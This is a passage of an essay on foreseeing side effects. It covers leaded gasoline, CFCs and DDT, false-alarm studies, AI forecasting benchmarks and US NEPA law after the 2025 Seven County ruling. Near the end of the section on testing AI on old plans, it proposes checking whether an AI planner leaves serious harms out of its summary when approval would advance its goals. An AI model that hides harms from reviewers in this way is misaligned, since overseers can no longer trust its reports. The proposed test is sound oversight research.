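GM had not tested the effect of leaded gasoline on the public. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, reports that the US Public Health Service had asked whether the fuel might be a "serious menace to public health". Thomas Midgley, who led the research, replied that GM had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data.

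In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. Midgley told reporters that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled the diluted product for over a year without reported harm. That was weak evidence of safety, because lead can build up in the body for years and nobody was examining the customers.

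At the end of that month, the US Bureau of Mines published a study of animals that had breathed exhaust from leaded fuel, and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". GM's contract with the Bureau gave the company control over the results and their timing. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, pointed out that the Bureau had ventilated the cages well and had not let lead dust accumulate. The study therefore could not have detected the harm that worried her.

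The Surgeon General's conference on leaded gasoline met in Washington on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that nothing else could prevent engine knock, although their own researchers had found that alcohol and benzene also did. The organisers had planned to hear from people with rival additives, but dropped that part and closed the conference after one day. Hamilton urged the industry to give up lead and look for a substitute. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had earlier refused to study the additive for GM because he wanted more freedom than the company offered. He predicted that year that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would depend on leaded fuel before the government noticed.

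The Surgeon General then appointed a committee of medical experts. It had a few months to review a study of about 250 men, including drivers and garage workers, some of whom had used leaded fuel for about two years. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none showed obvious outward signs of poisoning. In January 1926, the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban for the time being.

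It also warned that the study was small and short, that widespread use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It wanted further investigation, and one member asked for a search for less poisonous additives. According to Kovarik, nobody followed either recommendation. For the next 40 years, most of the research came from Robert Kehoe, medical director of the company that sold the additive. Officials and motorists remembered the verdict without its conditions, much as a summary can drop the caveats in a full report.

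A reviewer in 1926 could have used simple arithmetic to find a serious problem in the committee's estimate of lead in street air. The committee relied on a company test which suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. A gallon contained roughly 1.9 grams of lead, so a car that burned 500 gallons a year would have collected nearly 700 grams in its engine every year, which is hard to believe. The test engine had run for only 1,000 hours, and deposits probably build up at first and then stop growing. When independent scientists measured the air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than the committee had expected.

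She could also have asked how much lead the plan would release if it succeeded. In 1923 Midgley hoped to capture 20% of the gasoline market and earn $36 million a year at 3 cents a gallon, which implies 1.2 billion gallons:

1,200,000,000 gallons × 1.9 grams = about 2,300 tonnes of lead a year

If every gallon of gasoline in the country contained lead, the total would be about 11,400 tonnes of lead. Lead does not break down, and LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* reports that a Harvard study, which Hamilton had persuaded lead manufacturers to fund, had already found that it accumulates in bone. So the reviewer could have predicted that a known poison would build up in every city.

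She could not have predicted the main harm. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, the first convincing evidence that fairly low lead exposure reduces children's IQ came in 1979. By then, nearly 80% of American children aged six months to five years had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, according to a 1976 to 1980 survey cited in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. US guidance now calls for intervention at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

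McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of people alive in 2015 by a combined total of about 824 million points, a figure that *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* also cites. They took blood-lead measurements from national surveys, which began in 1976, and used records of leaded-gasoline consumption to estimate children's exposure in earlier years, back to 1940. They then applied published estimates of how IQ falls as blood lead rises and added up the losses.

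That is an average of 2.6 points for each of about 321 million Americans. The figures for people born before the surveys depend on the assumption that blood lead followed gasoline use, and some of the lead the surveys measured came from paint, pipes and food cans. The total could therefore be far off and still be very large. No parent would notice a loss of two or three points in one child, and *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that researchers often call such effects "clinically insignificant".

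### CFCs

Midgley also led the work on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide, which were poisonous, flammable or both, and leaks killed people. Midgley's team made a CFC in 1928 and tested it on guinea pigs. At a chemists' meeting in 1930, Midgley inhaled some of the gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither toxic nor flammable. He was right, and CFCs made refrigeration much safer.

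His account did not cover what would happen to the gas after it leaked, and nobody could have known at the time. The first theory of how sunlight creates and destroys ozone high in the atmosphere also dates from 1930, and it involved only oxygen.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out the danger in 1974. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom. The atom then takes part in two reactions:

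Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom from a CFC destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction and is released in a second, so it can then destroy another. One atom may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before something else removes it. With less ozone overhead, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

A reviewer assessing CFCs in 1930 could have asked where the gas would go and what would remove it. Nobody knew of anything that would remove it, so she might have worked out that it would accumulate. If factories release 1 tonne a year and the gas lasts 100 years on average, the air will eventually hold 100 tonnes. But accumulation alone doesn't show harm, and it would have been a poor reason to keep using the older refrigerants, which were killing people. She could have written "unknown" beside the long-term effects and asked for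 measurements. Those would have been difficult to make, because no detector was sensitive enough until James Lovelock invented one in the 1950s. In the early 1970s he used one to find CFCs in the air across the Atlantic, and concluded that they posed no conceivable hazard.

The scientists who saw that CFCs threatened the ozone layer did not foresee the most severe damage. In 1985, British researchers reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Models of ozone loss had left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles in the very cold air there.

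Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out CFCs and similar chemicals, on 16 September 1987, and every country later ratified it. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the recovery dates from the 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full report of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

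A single year's ozone hole is weak evidence about that trend. WMO (2026) describes the 2025 hole as one of the least severe in over two decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, which NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, attributes to unusual weather. NOAA's scientists still expect recovery later this century, and estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as it did in 2000.

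The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of that exemption. Emissions of the exempted chemicals, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The negotiators' assumption may have been reasonable in 1987, but somebody needed to check it as production grew.

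### DDT

The Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that DDT kills insects. In the winter of 1943–44, Allied authorities in Naples dusted more than a million people with insecticide, including DDT, to kill the lice that spread typhus, and the epidemic ended. Wartime tests had mainly checked whether DDT killed lice and mosquitoes and whether it poisoned the people who handled it. DDT did very well on both. It was also cheap, and one treatment lasted for months.

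Part of DDT's danger was known before civilians could buy it. In 1945, US government scientists reported that DDT collected in the fat of dogs and passed into their milk. That August, the Fish and Wildlife Service warned that careless use could harm wildlife, and in field tests it soon found dead fish and birds in heavily sprayed areas. Manufacturers still began selling DDT for farms, gardens and homes that year. They advertised its persistence as an advantage and did not mention where the chemical would end up.

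DDT also became less effective with use. Swedish houseflies had developed resistance by 1946, and some malaria mosquitoes in Greece had done so by the early 1950s. Suppose one insect in a million can survive DDT and passes this ability to its young. If spraying lets resistant insects leave ten times as many offspring as ordinary ones, then after *n* generations

resistant insects per ordinary insect = 10ⁿ ÷ 1,000,000

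After six generations, half the insects are resistant. Real populations take longer because many insects never touch the spray. Anyone who asked how insects would respond could have foreseen resistance, since farmers had already seen it with older insecticides.

Harm that spread through food chains took longer to discover. At Clear Lake in California, officials used DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. They added about 0.02 parts per million to the water, but scientists later found about 1,600 parts per million in the fat of dead grebes, or 80,000 times as much. Small organisms had absorbed the chemical, fish had eaten them, and the grebes had eaten the fish. In 1958, an Illinois scientist traced the deaths of robins to earthworms that had fed on leaves from sprayed elms. In 1967, the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe compared birds' eggs in old collections with recent ones and found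 that shells had become thinner after DDT came into use. Later experiments showed that a breakdown product of DDT caused the thinning.

A reviewer in 1945 knew that DDT lasted for months and collected in fat, so she could have suspected that it would build up in predators, but she could not have predicted that it would thin eggshells.

In 1972, the EPA banned nearly all uses of DDT on crops but allowed its use for public health, and American companies could still export it. That distinction matters when counting the lives DDT saved. Health workers who spray the inside walls of houses kill malaria mosquitoes with far less DDT than farmers spread over fields. Sri Lanka had nearly 3 million malaria cases in 1946 and 17 in 1963, after a campaign that relied heavily on DDT. The government then stopped most spraying, and by 1969 there were more than 500,000 cases. The American ban came three years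 later, so it cannot have caused this resurgence.

DDT's benefit was enormous, but it more plausibly prevented tens of millions of malaria deaths than the 500 million the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1970. That widely repeated estimate covers little more than two decades, so it implies over 20 million deaths prevented a year, when malaria was killing a few million people a year and about 50 million were dying annually from all causes.

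The most useful check would therefore have been to judge each use of DDT separately, by its own gains and losses. Indoor spraying against malaria could pass even if spraying cotton fields did not. Field spraying also exposed mosquitoes to DDT and helped them develop resistance, so some of the crop gains came with weaker malaria control.

### Judging the warnings without hindsight

The dates show how differently the three cases developed.

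| Product | First civilian sales | First warning of wider harm | Strong evidence of wider harm | Major restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | 1923 | 1922 | 1965–1979 | 1970s |
| CFCs | Early 1930s | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 |
| DDT | 1945 | 1945 | 1958–1967 | 1972 |

Officials set aside warnings about lead for about half a century. They had some of the evidence about DDT but did not know how the harm would spread. Nobody could realistically have foreseen the damage from CFCs in 1930, yet governments acted just 13 years after the first warning. Better foresight would have helped most with DDT, while for lead it was more important that someone have the duty and the money to continue the research.

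Such comparisons are easier to make once the outcome is known. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the researchers behind the fault-tree experiments, showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. One safeguard is to use only documents written before the outcome was known, such as the 1926 committee's caveats.

The critics also got some things wrong. Henderson told newspapers in 1924 that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could release enough gas to cause mania among passers-by. That did not happen, and an official who heard only this warning could reasonably have dismissed it. Some proposed alternatives had problems too. Benzene blends, for example, prevented knock, but benzene causes leukaemia.

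Choosing these three products creates a further difficulty, because they are famous for the harm they did. The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes (2001 and 2013). Every case study in the first volume concerns a warning that officials should have heeded. A reader of such a collection could conclude that every warning deserves action, just as a reader of Scott might conclude that every simplified plan fails.

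### How often warnings prove wrong

The Agency's editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution for the first volume, but found none suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts. They collected 88 cases in which somebody had alleged a false alarm. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted and scientists later had at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list gives these totals:

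| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

DDT and ozone loss are both among the 28 real risks. The US government required warning labels on saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the mechanism does not apply to people.

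Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their evidence shows that critics of regulation often cite bad examples, but it doesn't show how often warnings are wrong, because the 88 cases were sampled from complaints about warnings rather than from all warnings. Hansen and Tickner also did not count missed warnings in the same way.

The definition also keeps the number low. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false, but it does not count because no government restricted the vaccine, even though some frightened parents refused it. If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated alarms proved false, the total would rise from 4 to 47, or from 5% to 53% of the list. Cox (2007) objects in *Regulatory False Positives* that the original version of the study used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks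 as "real".

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971 that the researcher Edward Lawless had collected in the 1970s, and checked the warnings a generation later. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reports that 18 of the warnings proved valid and 13, or about 42%, did not. These were all prominent disputes, and the rate may differ for warnings that newspapers never covered.

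Mazur also looked for signs that could have distinguished the two groups at the time. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, rather than from a government official or a campaign group, and when no other health scares were already in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. These signs are only a rough guide, because both would have counted against Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that turned the public against DDT. Carson was writing as a journalist, shortly after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries.

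If four warnings in ten are wrong, a reviewer can't act on all of them or ignore them all. She has to compare the expense and harm of a precaution with the harm it might prevent. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one died. President Ford's government set aside $135 million to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. The epidemic never came, and the programme ended after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. Some people died or became ill because of the vaccine.

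This is one of the four genuine false alarms, but it was not obviously a bad decision. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, then on financial costs alone it was worth buying if the chance of a pandemic was above

$135 million ÷ (0.5 × $7 billion) = about 4%

The calculation leaves out deaths from a pandemic and harm from the vaccine. It also treats the choice as all or nothing. One government adviser suggested making the vaccine but storing it until the virus spread. The advisory committee never openly discussed his idea, though some members apparently rejected it during a break because distribution would take too long. Their concern had some basis, since only about a quarter of the doses in 1957 had reached people before the main outbreaks. But an open discussion could have compared the risk of delay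 with the risk of injecting 200 million people against a disease that might not return.

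## Whether AI planners would foresee effects that human analysts miss

An AI planner could know far more than any human analyst and still write a summary that omits an important effect. It has to foresee the effect, judge that it matters and report it to the reviewer, and being good at one of these does not make it good at the others. People failed at all three with leaded gasoline. Nobody foresaw the harm to children's IQ, the Surgeon General's committee judged that possible chronic disease was no reason for a ban, and officials forgot the committee's conditions.

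### Reasons to expect better foresight

The port's effect on rents depends on shipping routes, where companies build warehouses and how quickly builders can add homes. Few planning teams include experts on all three, but an AI system's training data covers each of them. This breadth helps most when the relevant facts are known but nobody has put them together, as with DDT's persistence and its build-up in fat. In 1930, wide reading would not have revealed that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, because nobody had yet worked out the chemistry.

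AI systems also don't get tired, so a model can fill in every probability in a large cross-impact analysis and repeat the work for fifty versions of the plan. It can also take the roles of the haulier, the tenant and the rival port to work out how each would respond.

In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, writes that he now thinks language models are close to competing with the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that they could not, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He points out that they can now solve important open problems in mathematics. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, so these results show that models can follow long chains of reasoning. But each step in a chain of social effects, such as "warehouse workers will move to the next town", holds only with some probability,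 unlike a valid step in a proof.

### Why social effects are harder to predict

A computer can check a proof or run a program in minutes, so a model can learn from millions of clear results. But a port may take fifteen years to affect neighbouring harbours. A recession in the meantime can hide the effect, and nobody can observe the same fifteen years without the port for comparison.

The necessary data may also not exist, as with the fishers' unwritten agreement to avoid the northern eelgrass beds. An older experiment, the Fragile Families Challenge, suggests how much this can matter. Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families from a child's birth and recorded nearly 13,000 variables. They gave 160 teams the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. In results published in 2020, the best entries explained only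 about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and around 5% of the variation in the other outcomes. They barely beat a simple model with four variables. Today's AI is much stronger, but it can't recover facts that the survey never recorded.

People also react to forecasts, and their reactions can make a forecast wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists this feedback as a limit of current forecasting methods. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI forecasting systems, lists it as an open problem. It could get worse as forecasts improve, because more people will act on them.

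Small errors can also grow. Suppose a planner expects container traffic to rise 3% a year when it will actually rise 2%. After *n* years,

forecast ÷ actual traffic = (1.03 ÷ 1.02)ⁿ

The forecast is 1% too high after one year, 10% too high after ten and 34% too high after thirty.

Human analysts face all of these difficulties too. An AI planner could be wrong about most distant effects and still be more useful than the people who now write impact statements, so the two have to be compared in tests.

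### A benchmark without an AI model

Shu's August 2026 benchmark of second-order policy effects looks like the test a reviewer would want. It contains 96 real public policies, in areas from energy to migration. Each policy has hand-assigned scores for features such as its benefit, the risk that people will game it and the risk that it will shift burdens onto others. Eleven methods then recommend whether to implement, modify, pilot or block each policy.

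However, all eleven are fixed rules, not AI models that read about a policy and predict its effects. The most elaborate one, the "side-effect simulator", works from the hand-assigned scores, so a person has already done most of the predicting.

In one check, the simulator flagged all seven types of side effect for every policy. It therefore flagged every important side effect (100% recall), but only 42% of its flags, or about three in seven, were correct (42% precision). When Shu limited it to two flags per policy, precision rose to 79% and recall fell to 74%. Shu accepts that these figures measure agreement with the benchmark's own coding, not with the policies' actual effects. The benchmark is more useful as a format for future tests, because it penalises false alarms.

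### Predicting what a software change will break

Indirect effects can be tested in software. An AI agent can change a program in a way that passes all of that program's own tests but breaks another program that relies on it. In *Software World Models* (October 2026), Su, Hu and colleagues trained a language model to predict such failures. They made changes in simulated software systems, ran the affected parts to see what broke, and used the results as training data.

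They scored the predictions with a measure called F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The trained model scored 0.571 on new systems, compared with 0.431 for the usual method, which flags everything that the records show as connected to the change. The model caught failures that spread through unrecorded connections, although the usual method was still better where the connection was recorded. This is encouraging because plan summaries often miss effects that spread through unrecorded connections. But these connections remained difficult in real software libraries, where a model scored only 0.198 on them even with details of how each program used the changed part.

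Su and colleagues could also reset a system and try several changes from the same starting point. A planner cannot do that with a town, so their success may not carry over to housing markets or welfare offices.

### Predicting who gains and who loses

In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to a reviewer's task. They collected 1,260 policies on AI, such as laws, export controls and funding programmes. They gave models evidence from before each decision and asked which of 12 broad groups the policy would affect, and whether each group would gain or lose.

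| Model | Finding the affected groups (F1) | Gain or loss for affected groups (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on earlier policies | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Much larger models without that training | 0.44 or less | 0.68 or less |

The models were better at predicting whether a group would gain or lose than at identifying which groups the policy would affect. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, since gain or loss is a choice between two answers. The pattern still matters because a reviewer can ask about any group in the summary but may never think of one that was left out. Showing the larger models similar earlier policies made them list fewer groups, so they missed more of the affected ones.

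The experiments also weaken the case for simulating many actors. Le and colleagues compared one prompt covering all 34 narrower groups with separate AI agents that each played one group. The single prompt did better with all three models they tried. Letting the agents talk for up to 20 rounds did not consistently improve the results.

In another experiment, simulated organisations took a particular action in 5.8% of cases without prompting, in 35.5% when a partner argued for it, and in 40.5% when the researchers merely listed it as an option. If simulated hauliers behave in the same way, they will tend to do what the planner has already thought of, so they are unlikely to show the planner anything unexpected. The models in these experiments were old by late 2026, and newer ones may be more inventive.

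A larger problem is that the reference answers for the 34 groups came from published expert analyses. If a model correctly predicted an effect that every expert had missed, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm. The benchmark can therefore measure how closely AI agrees with human analysts, but not whether it predicts effects they miss.

### Mentioning a possibility and then ignoring it

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a type of forecast in which more capable models did worse. They simulated 50 epidemics in which cases grew faster and faster until a public-health measure ended the growth. They gave the models only the rising part, as plain numbers, and asked for a range of forecasts. Across 27 models, the correlation between capability and long-range accuracy was −0.62. When cases rose in a straight line before a similar fall, more capable models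 tended to do better, with a correlation of +0.61.

The pattern also appeared in real data. In forecasts of 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962, the more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate twenty weeks ahead. They were also less accurate at forecasting American house prices three years ahead from the end of 2005, shortly before the crash. They detected the growth and projected it further, so their highest forecasts were much too high when it stopped.

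Telling the models what the numbers represented restored the advantage of the more capable models for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The models correctly identified those crises in 46 of 48 direct questions, so they had information about them. While forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. Its central forecast still followed the trend and was about seven million times too high. The reform was the event that mattered, but the forecast gave it almost no weight. A summary containing only the forecast would have omitted the possibility of reform.

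Most of these tests kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. But in a related test based on a strategy game, the pattern was stronger among models that reasoned longer.

### How AI compares with expert forecasters

On short-term questions about real events, the best AI systems are now about level with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports a score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

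By July 2026 the gap between AI models and superforecasters had probably closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of the superforecasters. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison relied on adjusting for differences in question difficulty.

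About half of the overall ForecastBench score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms, where a system can do well by copying the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined 527 ForecastBench entrants and found none that demonstrably beat the price it was given. Those entrants included the superforecasters, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems.

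The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's score for each season, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
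| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

AI forecasters depend heavily on finding recent evidence. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) tested eight AI agents on events after 1 July 2026. On the 54 questions that a prediction market also covered, all eight did worse than the market without search, but six came close to it or beat it with search. Even with search, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the full set of 287 questions. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four slightly older Claude models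 on 3,000 market questions without search. On events after their training, the models did only slightly better than giving every question the same average probability, and the newer versions were no better than the older ones.

### From the next few months to the next few decades

These contests are weak evidence of how well AI models would foresee effects decades away, partly because somebody else has already written the questions. A reviewer must first think to ask whether the smaller harbours will lose their pilots, and that is often the hardest part. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that AI models still struggle to write good forecasting questions on complex topics, and that in trials they assumed the existence of data that nobody had. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses, but it is right that the contests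 do not test this skill.

Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for a question that closes in three months, but it can mislead in longer forecasts. For the permit office that checks 10% fewer applications each year, a forecast of no change would be less than 3% out after three months but badly wrong after ten years.

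A reviewer also needs to know what difference the plan will make. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular action would change that chance. An AI system could correctly predict that the smaller harbours will close but wrongly attribute the closures to the port.

An AI planner's forecasts should also be consistent with each other, since a plan's later effects depend on the earlier ones. AI forecasters often answer each question separately and contradict themselves, for example by giving a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% than by at least 1%. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model trained to compare the reasoning behind related forecasts. Using this model reduced such contradictions by 82% to 90% and the Brier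 score, a measure of forecast error, by about 9%. However, the method handles only simple logical relations and doesn't yet work for large sets of linked events.

Long-range forecasters get very few results to learn from. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could score only the 38 near-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on these, but nobody can yet tell whose forecasts for later decades were right.

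### Testing AI on old plans

Researchers could avoid waiting for a plan's effects to appear by testing AI models on old plans whose results are known. Those results must not be in the models' training data. Telling a model to forget them isn't enough, because research that Li and colleagues cite found that a model told to forget information does not respond like one that never had it. A test on highways from the 1970s would therefore need a model trained only on text written before they were built.

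Any documents the model can search must also date from before the forecast date. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, agents searched news pages saved before that date, along with live web pages that another model had screened for later information. The screening model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it could not select pages for pointing to the right result. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Some leaks are hard to prevent. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that narrowly beat the superforecasters on old questions, but later information had leaked into 1.65% of its search results.

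A test of AI planners on old plans should include ordinary plans that did little harm as well as famous failures. Researchers would ask the model to list each plan's important effects without hints, then compare its list with what the original analysts wrote. American impact statements provide thousands of these analyses. To find out which effects a plan caused, researchers would also need to compare the place where it was carried out with similar places that had no such plan.

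The scoring has to count false alarms. Suppose the original analysts of 20 plans missed 40 important effects. One model lists 2,000 possible effects, including 36 of the 40, while another lists 100, including 20 of the 40. If checking each item takes an hour, a reviewer would spend about 56 hours per missed effect found with the longer list and 5 hours with the shorter one. The longer list might still be worth checking for a plan that could do enormous harm.

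The same test could also measure how well the model judges and reports effects. Researchers could ask it to rank the effects by importance, then write a two-page summary for someone who will approve or reject the plan. They could check whether the serious harms in the model's working notes also appear in the summary, and whether the model omits more of them when approval would advance its goals.

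A model trained only on text from before 1970 would probably be weaker than current systems because it would have much less to learn from, so a current system might do better even if this model failed. But if the model caught many effects that the original analysts had missed, with few false alarms, that would be much stronger evidence of foresight than another win on forecasting questions about the next three months.

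## Deciding how far to look, what to report and what to monitor

Even after making all these checks, a reviewer will not have traced every consequence of the plan, because the consequences have no natural end. The port attracts warehouses, the warehouses attract workers, the workers' children need a school, and the school needs a road. Each further step is less certain than the one before, and studying it takes money and delays the port's benefits. The reviewer has to stop somewhere, and in 2025 and 2026 American judges and officials moved the legal stopping point much closer to the project.

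The main case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). The Uinta Basin in Utah has large reserves of waxy crude oil, which producers haul over mountain passes in heated tanker trucks. In 2020, a coalition of seven counties applied to build an 88-mile railway from the basin to the national network, mainly to send more of this oil to Gulf Coast refineries. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings and published an impact statement of about 3,600 pages, including appendices.

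The Board studied the wetlands, wildlife and air along the line in detail, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining. It did estimate that the extra oil could cause between 0.04% and 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, the upper figure being about Sweden's share. The Board approved the railway in December 2021 over the dissent of one member, who thought the Board could refuse a line whose "entire purpose" was to stimulate drilling. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval in 2023 because the Board had not looked far enough. On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, though the justices disagreed about the reasons.

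### Separate projects and agency powers

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, started from the text of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the effects of the "proposed action", in this case 88 miles of track. In his view, the agency is not legally responsible for the effects of a separate project that someone else would have to start, such as an oil well or a refinery, even if that project is foreseeable. Similarly, an agency approving a highway need not study the houses that someone might later build nearby. The railway's own effects can still count when they occur later or far away, such as run-off that harms fish many miles downstream.

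Kavanaugh added that the Board has no power over drilling or refining, and that an agency need not study harms it cannot prevent. Courts should also accept any reasonable choice by an agency about how far to look. Even if an agency leaves out too much, a court need not cancel the approval unless the missing material might have led the agency to refuse it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so the Board could not lawfully refuse or restrict this railway because of the oil. The Board therefore could not have acted on anything it learned from studying the wells. By her reasoning, an agency with broader powers would have to examine a wider range of effects.

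The two opinions could lead to different reviews of the port expansion. Under Kavanaugh's, the agency that issues the permit must consider silt that drifts across the bay, but can ignore the warehouses because other companies would build them. Under Sotomayor's, the agency would first have to ask whether it could refuse or change the port because of the warehouses. It might have to study them if it may weigh the whole public interest, but not if it may consider only the safety of ships.

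Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) agrees with the majority that the proposed action is a sensible starting point. But in ordinary injury law, a third party's foreseeable act generally does not break the chain of causation, as Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court Part III* (2024) pointed out before the ruling. The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* adds that if the Board had refused the railway, the Court would readily have let owners of oil rights sue over their losses. The Court would then have accepted, for a lawsuit, the same link between railway and oil that it considered too remote for an impact statement.

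### The repeal of the government-wide rules

The White House had already begun to withdraw the regulations that told every agency how to carry out NEPA. They rested on a 1977 order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), published on 8 January, made the repeal final. The Council had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, but still concluded that without Carter's order it had no authority to bind other agencies.

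The Department of the Interior, which manages much of the federal government's land, followed on 24 February with its *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). It moved most of its procedures into a handbook, which is easier to change than a regulation. Officials may now study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place, outside their powers or dependent on a third party, but don't have to. The handbook encourages but does not require a comparison with the future without the project. The department says officials can describe effects as changes from current conditions, although that baseline hides slow decline.

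The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Narrowed NEPA Requirements* (2026) describes agencies' new procedures as barring new research. The Interior Department's wording is less strict. Its officials may commission research if they expect the results to be "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and the cost and time are not unreasonable. If they can't get the information at a reasonable cost, they record that it is missing and proceed.

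### Paterson's criticism and the costs of review

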